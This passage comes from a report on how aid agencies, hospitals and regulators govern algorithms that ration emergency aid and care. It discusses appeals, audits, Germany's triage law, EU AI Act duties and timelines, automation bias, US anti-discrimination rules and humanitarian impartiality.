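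The appeal must also be open to people the system failed. Someone whose fingerprint the scanner rejects can't be required to give one to complain, and a phone line doesn't help people who were left out because they had no phone. They need an official, at a desk or on a visit, who can confirm their identity another way, such as through a neighbour. The Colombian claimants also described obstacles to using the financial system, so winning an appeal might not have been enough to get them their money.

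Emergency aid may be nearly over by the time an appeal succeeds. If a family learns in week 2 of a 12-week food programme that it isn't on the list, appeals at once and wins eight weeks later, it gets only two weeks of food. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled on the 2020 payments in 2023, although lower courts hear such claims first. The claimants also complained that the planning agency had not announced whether it had finished choosing recipients, so they couldn't tell whether they had been rejected or should keep waiting.

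An agency with 400 places could hold back 20 for successful appeals, but 20 hungry families would then go without aid until the agency had heard the appeals. Holding places back is worthwhile only if appeals are quick and the people who win them are needier than those next on the list.

Many appeals can be a warning sign, as they were for the experts' score in Lebanon, but the number doesn't show how many were justified. Few appeals could mean few mistakes, or that hardly anyone knew how to complain. An agency should therefore publish how many appeals it received, how many succeeded and how long they took. It should also check some families who didn't appeal, because those who do are likely to be more confident and better connected. De Soye and Saghir argue that to win communities' trust, agencies have to listen and change course as well as explain what they are doing.

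### Checking the records without publishing them

Thieves and armed groups can use a published list of recipients to find out who has food or cash at home. The list can also reveal who is disabled or displaced. Removing the names may not be enough, since a table showing that a village's two disabled residents received extra cash identifies them to their neighbours. De Soye and Saghir report that in Lebanon, the belief that aid favours Syrians has increased tension and sometimes led to collective action against them. A public list of Syrian recipients could endanger those families.

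The rule is much safer to publish than the data. In *Sentencia T-067/25*, Colombia's Corte Constitucional (2025) held that public bodies should follow a principle of maximum disclosure for their automated systems, releasing as much as possible without disproportionate harm to other rights. The court also discussed publishing code without compromising people's data, and said judges must test an agency's claim that information has to stay secret.

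A confidential audit is usually better than publishing the records themselves. The agency gives an independent auditor the full data, the weights and the override log, and the auditor publishes the findings without names. Camacho and Conover's study worked much like this. Colombia's planning agency gave them the records, and they published charts of the scores and described the 45,000 identical ones without naming the municipality. But their paper came out years after the cheating. In an emergency, an auditor would have to look for bunching every week or two, which requires little more than counting the people on each side of the cut-off.

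Confidentiality can also protect the agency from embarrassment. To prevent that, the auditor should choose which records to examine and be free to publish unfavorable findings. The auditor should also visit some of the households, because a register full of invented families can look consistent.

### When the agency can't see inside its own software

An agency can't disclose a formula that its supplier keeps secret. In *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now based partly on 70 interviews, Coppi (2026) found that few aid organisations formally decide to adopt algorithms. Most algorithms arrive in updates and add-ons to software that the organisation already uses, sometimes without the user's knowledge.

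Aid agencies often choose software by price and treat it as a finished product. Coppi argues that this protects people too little, because the software keeps changing after purchase. An agency might test a beneficiary database thoroughly in January and find in June that an update has added a feature that flags "high-risk" households. Coppi advises agencies to assume that any outside system may contain algorithms, especially if it is proprietary and they can't audit it.

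According to the report, aid organisations can best reduce the risk by developing their own software with open-source systems and trusted suppliers, but most won't be able to afford this soon. A contract can secure some of the same benefits. The supplier could keep its code private but agree to show an auditor the criteria and weights in confidence, announce changes before they take effect, log every ranking, and give reasons that staff can pass on to applicants.

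The agency should also insist on the right to run matched-pair tests, which don't require seeing the code. These tests can show that the model treats two families differently, but not always why, so they are a poor substitute for seeing the weights when a family appeals. If a supplier refuses all of these terms, the agency may still be able to use its software for stock control or translation, but shouldn't use it to decide who receives food.

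## Who may set the rules, and what does the law require in an emergency?

Lawmakers, courts, doctors and aid agencies all set allocation rules, and it isn't always clear who has the final say. Germany's Constitutional Court ordered protection for disabled people in triage in 2021, but by mid-2026 the country still had no triage law. The European Union's AI law covers emergency calls and patient triage, but its main duties for those uses start only in December 2027. In the United States, the ban on disability discrimination still applies during a shortage. Aid agencies working abroad are bound largely by their own principles. Emergency exceptions mostly let officials skip procedures and rarely permit discrimination.

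### Germany's missing triage law

In 2020 a group of people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that Parliament had done nothing to protect them if intensive care beds ran out. Doctors relied on their professional associations' recommendations, which were not legally binding and ranked patients by their chances of successful treatment. The complainants feared that doctors would count their impairments as extra illnesses or signs of frailty and put them last.

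The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) that lawmakers had to act. It held that the constitution's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of a disability creates a specific duty to protect people when life-saving treatment is scarce, but it left Parliament to choose the method. Dederer (2021) points out in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that the judges accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness. The judges also suggested that more than one doctor should make each decision and that hospitals should keep records.

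Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. It allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and barred them from considering disability, age or frailty. Two doctors experienced in intensive care generally had to examine the patient independently and agree. The Pittsburgh points policy would have broken the rule on short-term survival, because it adds points for patients likely to die within a year and subtracts them for essential workers.

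Section 5c also banned *ex-post triage*, which means taking a bed or ventilator from one patient to give it to another. If all ten beds in a unit were full and one of the patients had a 5% chance of survival, a new patient with an 80% chance would have to wait. The ranking therefore mattered only when several people were waiting for a free bed. For this reason, *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argued that the ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant.

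Dederer argues that choosing between two waiting patients differs from taking a ventilator away from a patient, because both waiting patients are asking for help, while the patient on the ventilator is defending treatment that has already begun. The medical benefit of taking ventilators away also depends on how well doctors can predict survival, and the simulation of New York's guideline showed no clear increase in lives saved.

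Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c, arguing that it restricted their freedom to practise and choose treatments. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, goes further and argues that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs its own medical and ethical judgement. This argument is stronger against the ban on ex-post triage than against the rest of section 5c, which let doctors estimate survival and mainly barred them from choosing between patients for other reasons.

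The Court struck down section 5c in a decision published in November 2025, but did not rule on whether the section's content was right. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany*, the Court found that section 5c interfered with doctors' occupational freedom, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. In Germany, powers that the constitution does not give to the federation belong to the 16 states. The federation can legislate against infectious diseases, but the judges saw section 5c as dealing with a pandemic's consequences. Two of the eight judges dissented.

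The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands. A second Verfassungsblog article, *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), criticizes the Court for first finding "the legislator" at fault for doing nothing, then deciding four years later that the federal parliament was not that legislator.

Disability groups want the states to restore most of section 5c and add to it. In April 2026 the German Disability Council asked for uniform rules, a continued ban on ex-post triage, and a trained representative in each hospital to watch for stereotypes (Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*). It also wants doctors to stop comparing survival chances once they have found that each patient has a real chance, which goes beyond what the Court required. If doctors drew lots among those patients instead,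 they would usually save fewer of them than by choosing the ones with the best chances. The council replies that prejudice about disability is most likely to enter through such comparisons.

The states have mostly discussed how to proceed. Berlin's government told a member of its parliament in December 2025 that the states had the power to legislate and that all 16 should have the same rules (Wahlen (2025), *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*). In June 2026 the state health ministers agreed without opposition that Germany needs a law that protects disabled people and gives doctors legal certainty, but they decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or it has to be federal after all (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026), *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*).

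If beds ran out before then, doctors would again have only the constitution's general ban and non-binding recommendations to guide them. A company selling triage software in Germany would have the same problem, since no statute specifies which facts the software may use.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not decide who should get a ventilator. It regulates the software that helps make such decisions, with the strictest duties for uses it classifies as *high-risk*. Annex III of the Act lists several that matter in an emergency:

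- deciding on behalf of a public authority whether people qualify for essential benefits or services, including healthcare, or cutting those benefits
- evaluating and classifying emergency calls
- dispatching police, firefighters or medical help, or setting their order of priority
- triaging patients who need emergency care

The list leaves out some systems used in emergencies. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so Stanford's vaccine formula and a hospital's points table would probably fall outside it. A proxy means test is harder to classify, because a computer fits its weights to data. A charity that gives out its own food may not be acting for a public authority, so a system that selects its recipients may not count as high-risk. A forecast of hunger by district may also fall outside the list, because it does not assess anyone's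 eligibility. Software that performs only a narrow preparatory task, such as transcribing a call, can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not profile people.

Article 27 will require public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They will have to describe when and how often they will use it, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI. This would force a dispatch centre to consider callers who speak another language, but the article does not require it to run matched-pair tests or publish error rates by group.

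Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or rights. The agency must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reveal the exact weights. The article sets no deadline, so an explanation could arrive after a 12-week food programme has ended.

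### When the duties start

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, largely because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. The amendment entered into force in July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) give these dates:

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for benefits, emergency calls, dispatch and triage | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
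| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The original Act already set the 2030 deadline for public authorities to make older systems comply, although the law firm Cooley presents it as an extension. Triage software that is a medical device may belong in the second row instead of the first.

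Suppliers have an incentive to sell early because the rules are more lenient for older systems. A public dispatch centre that buys software in November 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply. A private hospital that buys a system that month may never have to comply, unless someone substantially modifies the system. According to Cooley, a supplier can also keep selling more units of the same model after the deadline if the design stays materially the same. Suppliers of language models change them often, so they may not keep this protection for long.

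The right to an explanation is outside the postponed part of the Act and formally began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. A person refused help by an algorithm before then will probably find the right hard to use.

One change in the 2026 amendment could help sooner. It lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It permits, but does not require, the kind of check for ethnic bias that researchers could not make with the Greek triage records.

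### Can a law make people pay attention?

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. No article sets a minimum share of triage or dispatch decisions that a person must review.

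Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of responsibilities does not match the causes of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act explicitly gives only the supplier a duty to address this bias. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and time pressure also contribute, and a hospital or dispatch centre controls those. A supplier could put a warning on the login page and claim to have complied, while the dispatch centre gives each operator 60 cases an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together to make the organisation using the system responsible too, though the text doesn't clearly do so.

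The duty is also hard to prove in court, because awareness is a state of mind. If a dispatcher accepts a wrong low priority and the caller dies, the dispatcher may have trusted the software too much, or may have weighed the case carefully and made the same mistake. It's impossible to tell which from one decision. Testing the dispatcher on many similar cases might settle it, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most lawsuits. They think courts will have to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records, for example to check whether operators approved decisions within seconds.

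People often disagree about the right answer. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a supplier treats a system as fair if it selects each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so it fails this test because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A supervisor might still judge the choice fair after looking at the candidates, and the supplier's threshold does not bind a court applying discrimination law. The problem is worse in triage, because nobody sees what would have happened to a patient under the other decision.

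Enforcing the duty too eagerly could also do harm. A supplier afraid of fines might design software that encourages people to override it, and frequent overrides can add more errors than they remove. More distrust would not have helped the Copenhagen dispatchers, who ignored many correct warnings of cardiac arrest. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI. The requirements could then change with the evidence, but a court would still have to decide how much overreliance is too much.

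It would be easier to enforce duties that leave a record, such as a limit on cases per reviewer, a minimum time per case, or regular tests with planted errors. An inspector can check those without knowing what anyone was thinking. They still wouldn't guarantee good judgement. The Colorado social workers and the bail judges all had full power to depart from the score, but the social workers showed good judgement and most of the judges did not.

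### Disability, clinical tools and federal AI in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so older civil rights laws supply most of the rules. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services clarifies how the ban applies to medical treatment. A hospital may not refuse care because of stereotypes about a disability, or because it considers a disabled person's life less valuable or a burden on others. It can still decline a treatment that would not work for a particular patient.

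These duties continue when a state adopts crisis standards of care. Alabama's exclusion of people with profound intellectual disability, which it withdrew in 2020, would be very hard to defend under these duties. A hospital may also have to make reasonable changes to a neutral score, such as adjusting the coma scale for a person who has never been able to speak. In 2020, Tennessee and Utah agreed to allow for such adjustments after complaints to the federal civil rights office.

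A second 2024 rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Unlike the EU's AI Act, it also covers tools that aren't automated, such as a paper points table. Since May 2025, healthcare providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

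The SOFA score overstates Black patients' risk without using race, so a hospital that looks for race among the inputs would miss one of the best-documented problems. The general ban still applies, but proving a violation is harder when nobody intended the disparity. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended disparities, which makes federal action against such a score less likely.

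A White House budget office memo, M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers the federal government's own AI. It sets extra duties for *high-impact* AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as those about medical treatment and federal benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and offer a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements is supposed to stop using the system unless it gets a waiver.

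The memo would cover a FEMA program that ranked disaster survivors for aid, or triage software in a veterans' hospital. It does not bind private hospitals or locally run 911 centres, where people are more likely to encounter AI in an emergency.

Both health rules and the memo were in force at the start of 2026, although a court had removed the parts of the section 1557 rule on gender identity. The administration can replace the memo at any time, and a department can rewrite its rules without a vote in Congress, but the bans in the underlying statutes are harder to change.

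### What binds aid agencies?

Humanitarian organisations have their own rule about who gets aid first. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's principle of *impartiality* forbids discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion. It requires relief for individuals to be "guided solely by their needs", with the most urgent cases first. The United Nations General Assembly made impartiality a guiding principle of UN relief in 1991.

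Somalia's aid plan, which ranks districts strictly by severity, follows this principle closely. A model that picks the people who would gain most from aid fits it less well, because those people may not be the neediest. Skipping homes that display a candidate's campaign signs, or giving food to government supporters first, violates it. But the principle does not specify how to measure need or how much error is acceptable, so an agency can intend to be impartial and still use a formula that misses half of the poorest households.

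How far the law enforces impartiality depends on the organisation. In armed conflict, the Geneva Conventions and their protocols require relief to be impartial and free of adverse distinctions. An ordinary charity must also obey the law of the country where it works and usually that of the country where it is based. UN agencies such as WFP generally have immunity from national courts, so a family excluded by a WFP formula normally can't sue. It has to rely on the agency's complaints process. Donors and the agency's governing board can also put pressure on the agency.

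This makes internal AI policies more important. In 2022 the UN system adopted ten principles for its use of AI, including fairness, transparency, accountability and human oversight. Under these principles, agencies should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross published its own AI policy in 2024.

Such policies can be stricter than the law, but outsiders usually can't enforce them. They also depend on an agency knowing that it uses AI, and it may not know if the algorithm arrived in a software update. An agency that doesn't routinely measure exclusion errors, such as WFP, can hardly know whether its targeting is impartial in practice.

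### Who can suspend a rule, and for how long?

Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier normally has to complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that an AI system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. For most of the emergency uses on the high-risk list, the supplier does this check itself. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, Article 46 lets a national supervisory authority allow an agency to start using a system before the check is complete. The permission lasts for a limited period while the supplier finishes the assessment, but the article doesn't set a number of days.

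Several safeguards still apply under the exception. The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on human oversight. It must also tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The agency still has to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although it may be exempt from reporting the results.

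Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without prior permission if there is a specific and imminent threat to life, but they must request permission during or after use, without undue delay. During a flood, for example, a rescue service could let new software rank calls on Monday and apply for permission on Wednesday. If the supervisory authority refused the following week, the service would have to stop using the software at once and discard its outputs, but it could not undo the effects of having sent any boats to the wrong streets. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint all the authorities that supervise AI.

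American exceptions vary in who decides and when they end.

| Rule | Who can relax it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for high-impact federal AI | The agency's chief AI officer | No fixed limit |
| Some duties to examine and stabilise emergency patients on site | The health secretary, once the president has also declared an emergency | Usually 72 hours, longer in a pandemic |
| Ordinary standards of hospital care | State officials | Until the state ends crisis standards |

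The rule in the first row gives an agency considerable freedom. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. An agency facing a hurricane could easily argue that testing would unacceptably obstruct its work. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, by which time most of the rescue work would be over.

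None of these officials can suspend the ban on disability discrimination. The federal civil rights office reminded hospitals of this in March 2020, when many states were preparing to ration ventilators.

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state can suspend some rights in a declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It can't suspend the right to life, and its measures may not discriminate solely by race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. That list omits disability and political opinion, but a government that put its supporters first would still have to explain why the emergency strictly required it, which would be difficult.

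A time limit also does little if the same official can keep renewing it. A federal public health emergency in the United States expires after 90 days unless the health secretary extends it. Successive secretaries kept the COVID emergency in force from January 2020 until May 2023.
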